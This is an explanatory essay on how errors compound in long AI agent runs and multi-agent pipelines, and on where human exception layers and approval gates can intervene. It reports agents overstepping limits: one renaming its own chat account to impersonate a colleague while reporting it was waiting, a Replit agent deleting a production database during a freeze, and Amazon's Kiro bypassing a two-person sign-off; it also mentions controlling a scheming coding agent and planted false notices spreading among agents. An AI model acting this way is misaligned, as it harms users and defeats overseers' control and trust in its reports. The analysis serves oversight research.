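# Compounding errors in AI agent workflows: why dashboards miss them and where people can step in

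## Agent workflows, dashboards and human exception layers

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions towards a goal and using tools to carry them out. Companies give agents work that takes dozens or hundreds of actions, such as repairing a program or checking a new bank customer's documents. Most actions depend on the results of earlier ones, so a mistake near the start can spoil much of what follows. Operators watch their agents through dashboards and keep people on hand for cases that software should not settle alone. Those people can help only if they learn of a problem in time to act on it.

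One example of such a mistake comes from a publicly released log of a run on *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark that puts agents to work in a simulated software company with simulated colleagues. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a running example. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It never found Turner. Logged into the chat as an administrator, it used the user administration page to change the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the false name.

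A *step* is one turn of an agent's loop, in which the model reasons, acts and receives a result. A *run* is the whole sequence of steps on one task, and research papers often call its record a trajectory. The *harness* is the software around the model that builds its input, calls the tools, tracks state and ends the run.

The Turner run took 98 actions in 22 minutes, or about 13.5 seconds a step. If the pace was even, the agent spent less than four minutes acting and about 18 minutes waiting. One run on a 2024 benchmark gives only a rough estimate, since a step that compiles a large program takes far longer and newer models work at different speeds. But it is enough to tell whether a given number of steps takes seconds, minutes or hours.

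An *error* is a wrong step or the wrong state it leaves behind. A *failure* is a run that does not do what the user asked. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts a step as an error only if it commits the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and leads away from every path that could still solve the task. A later step may offset the damage, so a run can contain an error and still succeed. The renaming easily meets the first two tests because it altered the chat system's user records and the agent could have searched the directory instead. The third test is less clear, because the agent could have gone back and searched afterwards. It never did, although Wang and colleagues note that two observations in the log contained evidence that something was wrong.

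A *dashboard* displays measurements aggregated over many runs, such as crash rates, response times and cost, and usually sends alerts when they cross set thresholds. Such a dashboard would probably have given little warning of the Turner run, because the agent kept producing orderly status reports and one stalled run hardly changes an average over thousands. Only two of the 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent, and a count of actions gives each of them the same weight as an action spent waiting.

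### How long agents work unattended

At the start of 2026, 22 minutes was a long time for Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent, to work without human contact. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long the agent works before it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds, or three to four steps at the Turner pace. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, or about 200 steps at the same pace, and then fell slightly.

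Companies have since made much stronger claims. In Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, an executive of the advertising group describes coding agents that worked for 36 to 48 hours. At 13.5 seconds a step, a single agent would take between 9,600 and 12,800 steps in that time. He also says the agents made no mistakes, a claim that deserves some caution because much of the checking he describes consists of agents testing and reviewing one another's work.

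Other measures describe how hard the delegated work is but are easily mistaken for running times. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person. Anthropic points out that this does not directly measure how long the model runs. The share of work that agents finish alone is more useful for oversight. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's claim that its agents now complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. In the other 54%, then, either a person had to step in or the agent did not finish.

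The number of agents per person is growing too. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday in its research organisation. Researchers there could not follow all of that work as it happened, even if they did nothing else.

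It is harder to establish how much of this work changes anything in the world. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of "action" tools, which edit files, run code or move money, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The figure comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), where it is a share of total tool use. But Stein estimated use from downloads of 3,854 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, and did not observe whether agents called the tools afterwards. General-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer drove much of the rise, and an agent can use a browser just to read a page. The 65% is therefore good evidence that agents increasingly have the means to change things, but weaker evidence of how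 often they do. Most of the action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files.

Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls from its public API, and Claude judged only 0.8% of the actions irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude had limited information about what customers' systems did after each call. Even a low rate adds up over a long run. At 0.8%, 98 actions would include an average of about 0.8 irreversible ones. Actual runs will vary, since an agent that answers customers sends many emails and one that cleans up code may send none.

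### What a human exception layer is

*Human exception layer* here means the rules, queue, people and powers used to move defined cases from the automated path to a person. The term has no settled technical meaning. The rules consist of *triggers*, which are conditions that send a case to a person when software finds they are met. The powers matter as much as the rules. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists what a person must be able to do for oversight to be meaningful: inspect the evidence, reject or change a plan, pause the agent, revoke its credentials and restore a safe state.

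*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) probably has the closest published description of a human exception layer. It says that people cannot approve each action once chains of actions grow long and complex, and it calls for "structured human decisions at defined intervention points", matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. But its notion of oversight is broader than an exception layer, since it also includes continuous monitoring and the review of work in batches.

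A human exception layer differs from two older arrangements. *Human in the loop* is used loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to any system that people actively help operate, even by labelling data. For agents, it often has the narrower meaning that a person approves every action before it happens. *Human on the loop* means that a person watches over the agent's work in general and steps in at will.

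These forms of oversight would have worked very differently in the Turner run. Approving every action would have meant 98 requests, one every 13.5 seconds, 81 of them about an agent that was waiting for a reply. The renaming would have been among the first 17. A careful reviewer might well have refused it, though Mitchell and colleagues describe how users who face a stream of such requests stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. A general supervisor who looked in at a random moment would most likely have seen an agent waiting for a colleague to answer, which would not have looked unusual. An exception layer with a trigger on changes to user accounts would have called a person once, at the renaming. Wang and colleagues read the task as never authorising such changes, so the rule would have been easy to justify, but someone would have had to think of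 it beforehand.

As users gain experience, they tend to stop approving every action. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but Anthropic found that newer users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That seems plausible for programmers sitting at the screen, but it applies poorly to an agent that runs unattended overnight.

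In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same gap by studying incidents. They sorted 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents. Every kind occurred both where users took part in each contribution and where the agent led the work. Close involvement therefore doesn't guarantee that breakdowns will be avoided, although reported incidents can't be used to measure how often either arrangement fails. Wang, Zhu and colleagues observe that practitioners often have to choose between delegating fully and approving every step. An exception layer is one example of the intermediate controls they argue users need.

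### The timing condition

A person who receives an exception can prevent lasting harm only if the whole process is fast enough. With all times counted from the error onwards, the condition is

*D + Q + A < H*

where *D* is the time until something detects the error, *Q* the time the case spends in the queue, *A* the time a person needs to decide and act, and *H* the time until the harm can no longer be undone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar sequence for intervention in general, from detecting to understanding, deciding and intervening. The step of understanding falls inside *A* here and may well take up most of it. The same work stresses that a late stop can prevent further damage and still leave the earlier consequences in place.

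The left side grows quickly when measured in steps. While a case waits ten minutes in a queue, an agent at the Turner pace can take 44 more steps, unless the trigger also pauses the agent. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it. At the Turner pace, an agent would take more than 500 steps in that time, and for data that someone has already copied, *H* may have passed in the first few minutes.

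*H* also depends on the harm, and a single run can cause several. In the Turner run, an administrator could have restored the account's old name at any time, so *H* was long for that harm. Once the wrong colleague had read the message, however, nobody could undo that harm. For the task itself, *H* lasted until the run ended, because the agent could still have found the real Turner until then. Research on coding agents suggests that such chances often close well before the end of a run. In one case from *Failure as a Process* (2026), the agent entered the wrong directory at step 2 and was past recovery by step 6 (the point of *lock-in*), but the first visible sign appeared only at step 23.

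For some actions *H* is practically zero. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues recount that the founder learned of the deletion after it was complete. A *gate*, a point at which the agent must wait for a decision before it may act, could have helped prevent the deletion, but faster review would not have.

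A gate changes the condition because the harmful action has not happened yet. Time spent queueing and deciding delays the work but no longer has to fit within *H*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies this to a coding agent that its operators plan to shut down if they confirm that it is scheming against them. The objection to this plan is that detection and shutdown take time, during which the agent's code may reach a product. The paper's answer is to hold every change out of the shared code until it passes review, so that the delay that matters is the pipeline's rather than a person's. Some detections will still come after a change has gone through. The operators must then trace and remove everything the agent has contributed since the last clean version, and the original condition applies again.

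Human approval has to come before the action, and the agent must not be able to bypass it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes asking after an irreversible action as notification rather than control. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, bypassed the two-person sign-off required for production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours.

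Even when an approval gate works, it stops only the action awaiting approval, and that request may already be based on an earlier error. If the Turner agent had needed permission to send its message, the reviewer would have seen a polite question to Alex about where a repository was.

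## How a wrong step spreads through one agent's run

The damage from mistakes like the Turner agent's change of name over a long run depends on how often an agent makes them, how often it repairs them, and whether one mistake makes the next more likely. Simple probability models separate these effects, and researchers have now labelled enough real runs to test those models.

### Independent errors, with and without repair

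Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent of one another, and any error ruins the run. A run of *n* steps then succeeds with probability

*P* = *p*ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without an error in 36% of runs. At 99%, it does so in 82% of runs. But the 99% agent would get through all 98 steps of the Turner run without an error only 37% of the time.

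Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for run length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If each step has accuracy *p*, the success rate drops to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For *s* = 50%, that gives 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A gain from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable run ten times longer.

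Real agents repair some of their errors. Suppose the agent, or a test it runs, catches and fully corrects each error with probability *c* before the next step. Only a fraction (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) of steps then does lasting damage, and

*P* = (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))ⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time (*p* = 0.95) and repairs 80% of its errors (*c* = 0.8), a 20-step run succeeds 82% of the time. An agent that is right 99% of the time and repairs nothing does equally well, so a good check can raise the success rate as much as a much better model. The success rate still falls exponentially with the number of steps, reaching 13% for both agents at 200 steps. Only successful repairs count towards *c*, so an agent that notices an error and fixes it badly gains nothing.

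This version gives the agent one chance to repair each error. Agents can often go back and fix errors later, which changes the arithmetic more. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes a chain with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of returning at every step. If an agent leaves the track with probability 5% and returns with probability 20% at each step, its chance of being on track levels off at about 80% instead of falling towards zero as the run gets longer.

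That result holds only if every error can be repaired. If a few errors cannot be undone, such as deleting data that has no backup, the chance of avoiding them all still shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer, but much more slowly.

### Errors that lead to more errors

So far we have assumed that making an error doesn't change the chance of making another. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tests this assumption on 2,518 runs: 1,851 on terminal tasks (labeled "computer use" in the paper), 565 on software repairs and 102 on bioinformatics analyses. The terminal and software runs came from existing collections and used 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

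Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well on which step contained the mistake, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Every step in the software and terminal runs also has a checked label of correct or incorrect. The science runs have no such labels, so they are not included in the step-to-step rates.

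After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%, or about 14 and 11 times as high.

Errors therefore come in clumps, and for a given number of errors, clumping leaves more runs with none. The table compares the share of error-free runs that annotators found with the shares that two simple models would give for a run of average length, about 30 steps.

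| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps, as a share of all steps | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Clean runs if errors were independent | 26% | 3% |
| Clean runs if only the previous step mattered | 40% | 18% |
| Clean runs found by annotators | 54% | 55% |
| Runs with a mistake that still solved the task | 72% | 19% |

Even a statistical model that uses the two measured error rates predicts fewer clean runs than actually occur. Differences in run length explain some of the gap, since short runs are more likely to stay clean, but probably not all of it, especially in computer use. The more likely explanation is that some tasks are too hard for the AI model attempting them, and errors are concentrated in those tasks.

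The 14-fold jump probably overstates how much one error causes the next. A wrong step suggests that the run is hard, and in a hard run the next step is more likely to be wrong even if the earlier error did nothing to cause it. The jump is still useful for monitoring, because a wrong step is a strong warning of another, whatever the reason.

### Correct steps that build on a wrong state

After a wrong step, the next one was correct 60% of the time in software engineering and 42% of the time in computer use. Those runs had not necessarily recovered, because the annotators judged each step by the information available to the agent at the time. A step that followed sensibly from a false assumption could therefore count as correct.

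Adding up a list of numbers shows how one wrong step affects later ones. Suppose the numbers are 12, −5 and 30, and the agent reports running totals of 12, 17 and 47. The second total should be 7. The third step correctly adds 30 to 17, but its answer is still off by ten, and so is every later total until someone corrects the second step. The waiting steps in the Turner run were also correct only if the earlier mistake is taken as given.

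The study counts a run as recovered if it eventually solves the task. Only 30.5% of runs with a mistake recovered. That average depends heavily on the mix of tasks, because about three quarters of the runs with mistakes were in computer use, where 19% recovered, compared with 72% in software engineering. The study attributes the difference to feedback. In software engineering, a failing test or an error trace reveals a bad edit and a passing test confirms the repair, whereas terminal tasks provide less of both kinds of feedback.

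Within each of these two fields, recovery rates differed by at most two percentage points between agents that acknowledged their mistake and agents that did not. In the repair model, *c* therefore seems to depend more on what the environment can confirm than on what the agent realises. The preprint calls its recovery findings "directional" and still has placeholders for further analysis of them. The models are also about a year old, so current agents may recover more often.

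A judge model read each run and sorted 6,967 mistakes into root faults, which are fresh errors, and inherited faults, which follow from an earlier one. Root faults made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, were the most common kind of mistake, but only 35% of them were root faults, compared with 69% of reasoning errors. Reasoning and planning errors together made up 46% of first mistakes.

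Someone who looks only at the end of a failed run will therefore mostly find broken commands, though the cause is often a false belief or a bad plan much earlier. Fixing the last broken command is unlikely to help for long. A second judge model agreed only moderately on which faults were inherited (kappa 0.64). The judges also inferred causes from reading the runs, and nobody reran the tasks with the earlier error removed. The overall shift from fresh to inherited faults is therefore more reliable than the label on any single mistake.

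In 588 of the failed runs (43%), annotators found no mistake they could mark as the turning point. The paper concludes that failure built up gradually in these runs. This is plausible because it counts a step as an error only if the step leads away from every path to a solution. An agent could make a series of poor choices that each left some path open and still run out of time. Some of these runs may also contain errors that the annotators missed. In either case, a trigger set off only by a clearly wrong step would rarely fire in these runs.

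### Models that condition on their own errors

One error can cause another by changing something that later steps depend on. If an agent breaks a configuration file, later commands that rely on the file will fail. Errors in the record of the run can also lead to new ones. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and if the record is full of mistakes, another mistake may be the likely continuation. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*.

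The test task required no planning. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. When answering without written reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error less than half the time.

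To separate the effect of longer inputs from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that had a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy still fell somewhat below its starting level, which they attributed to input length. It fell further as they inserted more errors. Because they inserted the errors themselves, hard tasks cannot explain this further drop, though they might explain the clumps of errors in real runs.

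Larger models were better at long runs but no better at handling errors in the history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they got worse as the number of errors in it increased.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer and are trained by reinforcement learning to reach correct results, behaved differently. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training makes models less inclined to continue a pattern, or that removing the thinking from earlier turns helps them approach each turn afresh. They conclude that thinking "fixes" self-conditioning. The evidence is good for this task and this family of models, but it doesn't establish the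 same for every reasoning agent. Their accuracy measure also counts a turn as correct when the model adds the right number to a total that is already wrong, so a model can resist self-conditioning without correcting earlier errors.

Real tasks give only rough evidence of how often self-conditioning occurs. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from other benchmarks and estimated that something similar appeared in 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress because of them, but a corrupted state could produce much the same behaviour.

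The distinction affects which repair will work. If the record is the problem, clearing it should help, and Sinha and colleagues found that non-thinking models lasted longer when they saw only the most recent turns. Asking models to check their earlier totals worked less well, partly because they made new errors while checking. But clearing the record doesn't fix a broken file, and it can remove information the agent needs.

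Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that success fell faster as the number of steps grew when models received only a carried-forward state and a window of recent turns instead of the full history. Mittal tested nine models on synthetic tasks such as tracking account balances or applying a series of edits to a string. Sinha's task suits a short window unusually well because the model needs only the last total and the next word.

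### LeCun's argument that errors must grow exponentially

Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, made the first of these models famous as an argument against language models in general. Language models are *autoregressive*, meaning that they generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token depending on those before it. If each token has probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. In posts reproduced on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun adds that training can reduce *e* but cannot eliminate the problem, and concludes that a solution would require models that are no longer autoregressive.

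Miranda points out that the algebra is sound and that the dispute is over whether to assume that *e* is constant, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. Miranda proposes to test these assumptions by comparing the formula with the two-state chain on systems that have a strict automatic checker, but reports no results yet.

The formula also treats every token as equally risky. At *e* = 0.1%, an answer longer than about 700 tokens will more likely than not contain an error, and a single agent step can use hundreds of tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in the 5–10% of tokens where the model faces a real choice. Suppose 70 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are of this kind, each with a 0.5% chance of error, and the rest carry almost no risk. The answer is then correct 70% of the time, compared with less than 1% if all 1,000 tokens carried the 0.5%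 risk. Success still falls exponentially with the number of real choices, but more slowly than if every token were equally risky.

Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption. Lex Fridman had asked him whether generation might correct itself because training pulls the model towards the truth. The labelled agent runs clearly contradict independence, but this only partly helps LeCun's critics. Because errors clump, more runs are free of them than independence would predict, but the runs that do go wrong contain several errors each, with an average of about 7.5 wrong steps in computer use.

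A comment under the forum post *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* gives another argument for the pessimistic conclusion, which is that a model that learns by imitation must generalise further from its training data as its own output accumulates. Self-conditioning looks like an example of this. The Qwen3 result suggests that reinforcement learning could be a remedy within autoregressive models, because it trains a model on text it generated itself, including its mistakes.

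The weakest premise is that no error is recoverable. In the September 2026 data, 44% of the solved software runs and 23% of the solved computer-use runs contained a mistake. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, compared failed runs from an older and a newer model and found that the newer one was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

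METR found in the same paper that the length of task a frontier model completes half the time had doubled about every 207 days. This trend is compatible with LeCun's formula, although many people take it as a refutation of him. If errors are rare, this length, the 50% horizon, is about 0.69/*e*, so halving *e* doubles it. The trend does undermine the practical conclusion that autoregressive models are doomed, which requires *e* to stop falling before models can do the tasks people care about.

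Mittal argues for something close to a floor on the error rate per step. Reliability per step rose with model size but stayed below 1 on every non-trivial task. Mittal calls eventual collapse a mathematical certainty, but that follows only if agents never recover from errors. The models tested are also old, and include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. On a task where the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool, seven of the nine models succeeded every time at 2 steps, and none succeeded more than 33% of the time at 16. But one small model's success rate rose from 7% at 4 steps to 33% at 16, which steady decay would not predict.

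Mittal's projections for longer tasks should not be used without recalculation. Mittal presents them as following from a mean step reliability of 0.61, and gives 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100. But 0.61 to the power 8 is about 2%, and to the power 100 it is practically zero. Averaging may explain the mismatch. If some models are nearly perfect on some tasks and almost always fail on others, their average success on long runs will be far higher than their average reliability implies.

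### Whether the risk rises or falls during a task

The hardest premise to test is that the risk of failure stays constant. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, stated it most clearly for agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If any step of a task could end the attempt, and longer tasks have more steps, then an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of the task, counted in the time a person would need. METR's 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and its 80% horizon should be about a third as long. The 80% horizons METR measured were shorter, between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon.

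In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a fit of the same kind of data with a Weibull curve,

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

where *S* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, λ sets the time scale and *k* the shape. At *k* = 1 the curve is Ord's original half-life. Below 1, the hazard, meaning the risk of failing in the next minute, appears to fall as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

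If the hazard fell during a run, an agent that had survived the first hour would be safer in the second. That would seem to conflict with Mittal's finding that accuracy dropped from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that Ord's curve cannot show whether the hazard falls within a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and half have one of 100 minutes, with a constant hazard in each. Average success is 25% at 100 minutes and 12.5% at 200. Three quarters of runs fail in the first 100 minutes, but only half of the remaining runs fail in the next 100, so the risk seems to fall even though it is constant on every task. Differences between tasks can be misleading here, as they can in the step-to-step error rates.

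Repeated runs of the same task offer a way to test whether the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a task should both succeed about as often as one run of a task twice as long. If it rises within tasks, the pair should do better than that. In METR's first set of run data, pairs of runs from five frontier models did better, which counts against a constant or falling hazard. In the updated set, the result depends on how METR obtained its human completion times. Zhao cautions that the test assumes, among other things, that a short task behaves like the opening part of a long one, and that the apparent rise could instead mean that human completion time is a loose measure of difficulty. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment would have to vary the length of the same task.

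Whatever the cause, operators who need high reliability face a problem because the models give very different 99% horizons and the data do not show which is right. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the half-life model puts the 99% horizon at about nine minutes, while a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 puts it at about half a minute. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and, according to Ord, gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's.

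## How errors pass from one agent to another

Many workflows divide a task among several agents. One may read documents, another do the calculations and a third write up the result. Each agent usually receives the previous agent's conclusion without most of the material behind it. If that conclusion is wrong, the next agent can do its own part correctly and still pass on an error.

### From a misread figure to an approved memo

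Suppose a company had revenue of $40 million last year and $44 million this year, and an agent reading the accounts misreads the second figure as $54 million. A second agent calculates growth. A third plans hiring for the company's 200 employees, using the rule that staff numbers should grow at the same rate as revenue. A fourth edits the plan into a memo, which a manager approves.

| Stage | What the agent hands on | Correct version | What a checker needs to catch the error |
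|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Revenue of $54 million | $44 million | The right page of the accounts |
| Calculation | Growth of 35% | 10% | The accounts for both years |
| Planning | 70 new posts | 20 | The accounts, the headcount and the staffing rule |
| Memo | "Strong demand justifies a larger team" | A much weaker case for hiring | A record linking the sentence to every earlier stage |

At the first stage, a checker only has to compare two numbers. At the second, a checker who merely repeats the division will get 35% again and pass it. By the last stage, the memo no longer includes the revenue figure, so a reader would have to doubt the phrase "strong demand" before looking for it. Readers are less likely to doubt an approved memo, because it looks as if someone has already checked it.

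Singh and Pawar, in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested a similar sequence with four agents that analyse company finances. They automatically inserted 346 hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) at the first stage, using material from the FinanceBench benchmark. They then followed each one as it went from a raw fact to a derived figure, then into a narrative, and finally into a conclusion that had passed editorial approval, a state they call "invisible". The share of errors that escaped detection was 24.6% at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third. GPT-4o, used as a detector, found 72.0% of the errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the last.

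Singh and Pawar model this as a Markov process, in which an error's chance of escaping depends only on its current state. If so, multiplying the three escape rates should give the share of errors that survive every handoff, which comes to 10.6%. But 23.7% reached the final output undetected, so multiplying the rates would make a pipeline look safer than it is. This may be because some errors are harder to spot than others in any form, so an error that escapes once is more likely to escape again.

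The study also found that, with the same verification tools, 16.2% of the errors survived when checks ran at each handoff, compared with 58.4% when they ran only at the end. Checking only at the end was just 2.3 percentage points better than no checking. These survival rates evidently count something different from the 23.7%. They also come from planted errors in one kind of financial pipeline, and errors that agents make themselves may be easier or harder to catch.

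### How far one error can spread

In the memo example, each stage produces one document. In practice a growth rate might also go into a budget and a sales forecast. Let *R* be the average number of wrong items that each wrong item produces at the next handoff. One original error then leads to an average of *R*ⁿ wrong items at the *n*th handoff.

If a wrong growth rate goes into three documents and, on average, half of them rely on it without anyone noticing, *R* is 1.5. After five handoffs, that gives an average of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, wrong items. With *R* = 0.8, the average is 0.33, so at least two thirds of such errors have died out by then, though a few may have spread widely.

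Cleanup means finding the original error and every wrong item that came from it, not only those at the last handoff. On average, that is 20.8 items when *R* = 1.5 and 3.7 when *R* = 0.8. A check that stopped half the spread would lower an *R* of 1.5 to 0.75, so even an unreliable check can be enough to make errors decline rather than grow.

*R* is unlikely to stay constant, however. If every item in Singh and Pawar's pipeline fed two others and the escape rates still held, *R* would be about 0.5 at the first handoff and 1.8 at the third. Later checks would be less likely than the first to catch an error that reached them.

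### A false notice in six agent frameworks

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of spread in six popular frameworks for building groups of agents. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions, then calculated the share of agents whose output repeated or relied on it. Agents that explicitly rejected the notice did not count toward this share.

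In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the notice, even in some groups with a reviewer. In chains, where each agent passes work to the next, the notice spread one agent at a time. In star arrangements, it spread to all the workers at once after the central agent adopted it. In meshes, where agents broadcast to one another, it reached nearly every agent within three message steps.

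Their model of the spread explains why meshes are so fast. If each colleague who repeats a claim has a probability β of convincing an agent, then hearing it from *k* colleagues convinces the agent with probability

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

The fitted value of β for the mesh was 0.37, so three colleagues together would pass an error to another agent 75% of the time. The formula treats these as three independent attempts, but all three colleagues may be repeating the same notice, and the agent receiving it treats repetition much like confirmation.

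The model also has a recovery rate δ, the probability that an agent drops the claim in a given round. A small error should grow at first if βρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the communication network, a measure of how strongly messages multiply as they circulate. Xie and colleagues define βρ/δ as a risk indicator, but call it "auxiliary" and use it only as a diagnostic when δ is not close to zero. In their fits, δ was at most 0.025, so the indicator would be about 59 for a fully connected mesh of five agents and infinite for the star, where δ was zero.

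The indicator also fails for a strict one-way chain, which has no loops. The chain's spectral radius is zero, so the indicator predicts no growth, yet an error can still pass down every link. In the layered arrangement that Xie and colleagues tested as a chain, adoption reached 92%. The indicator may help compare networks with loops, but a low value doesn't mean a pipeline is safe.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as agents build on them, an effect they call consensus inertia. As evidence, they report that the error is present in 1.0 rounds before an intervention at step 2, 2.9 before one at step 4 and 3.9 before one at step 6. This count can only grow with time, and it measures how much wrong material has built up, not whether the agents would resist a correction.

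The 100% adoption rates need caution too. Models are trained to follow their instructions, so the first agent had good reason to believe the notice. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as ordinary input, it reached the final product in fewer than 12% of runs in nearly every setting. When the same kind of claim cited an authority such as company policy, it succeeded in at least 85% of runs in five of the six frameworks. Agents can evidently reject a false claim, but they are much less likely to do so when it cites an authority.

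### When later agents reduce the error

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors shrank as work passed between agents. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and any earlier answers, then wrote its own answer. Software split every answer into claims and scored each from 0 (supported) to 1 (unsupported), using reference facts and a judge model.

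In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. From one agent to the next, 35% of the tracked claims were corrected, 19% became less wrong, 21% stayed wrong, 7% got worse and 11% disappeared from the text. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, which suggests the later agents removed some true statements along with the false ones.

The order of the models explains part of the improvement. Each model's average score matches the average for one position, so GPT-5.3 evidently always went first in these runs and LLaMA-3-70B always last. In a separate test of different orders, chains ending in LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending in GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. But GPT-5.3 had averaged a worse 0.418 when it went first, so seeing earlier drafts probably helped too.

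Later agents removed errors here but spread them in the other two experiments, most likely because of what they could check the text against. A model can compare a false statement about photosynthesis with what it learned in training, but it has no such knowledge of a company's unpublished revenue or of where a team keeps its data. The form of the text also matters, because Jamshidi's agents rewrote one explanation several times, whereas Singh and Pawar's turned figures into calculations and then into prose.

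Giving an agent access to evidence may therefore help more than adding another agent to read the output. In a comparison by Jamshidi and colleagues, a single agent that retrieved outside documents had an accuracy of 0.815, compared with 0.769 for the chain of agents. The chain had the better hallucination score, 0.272 against 0.352, so the two methods seem to fix partly different problems.

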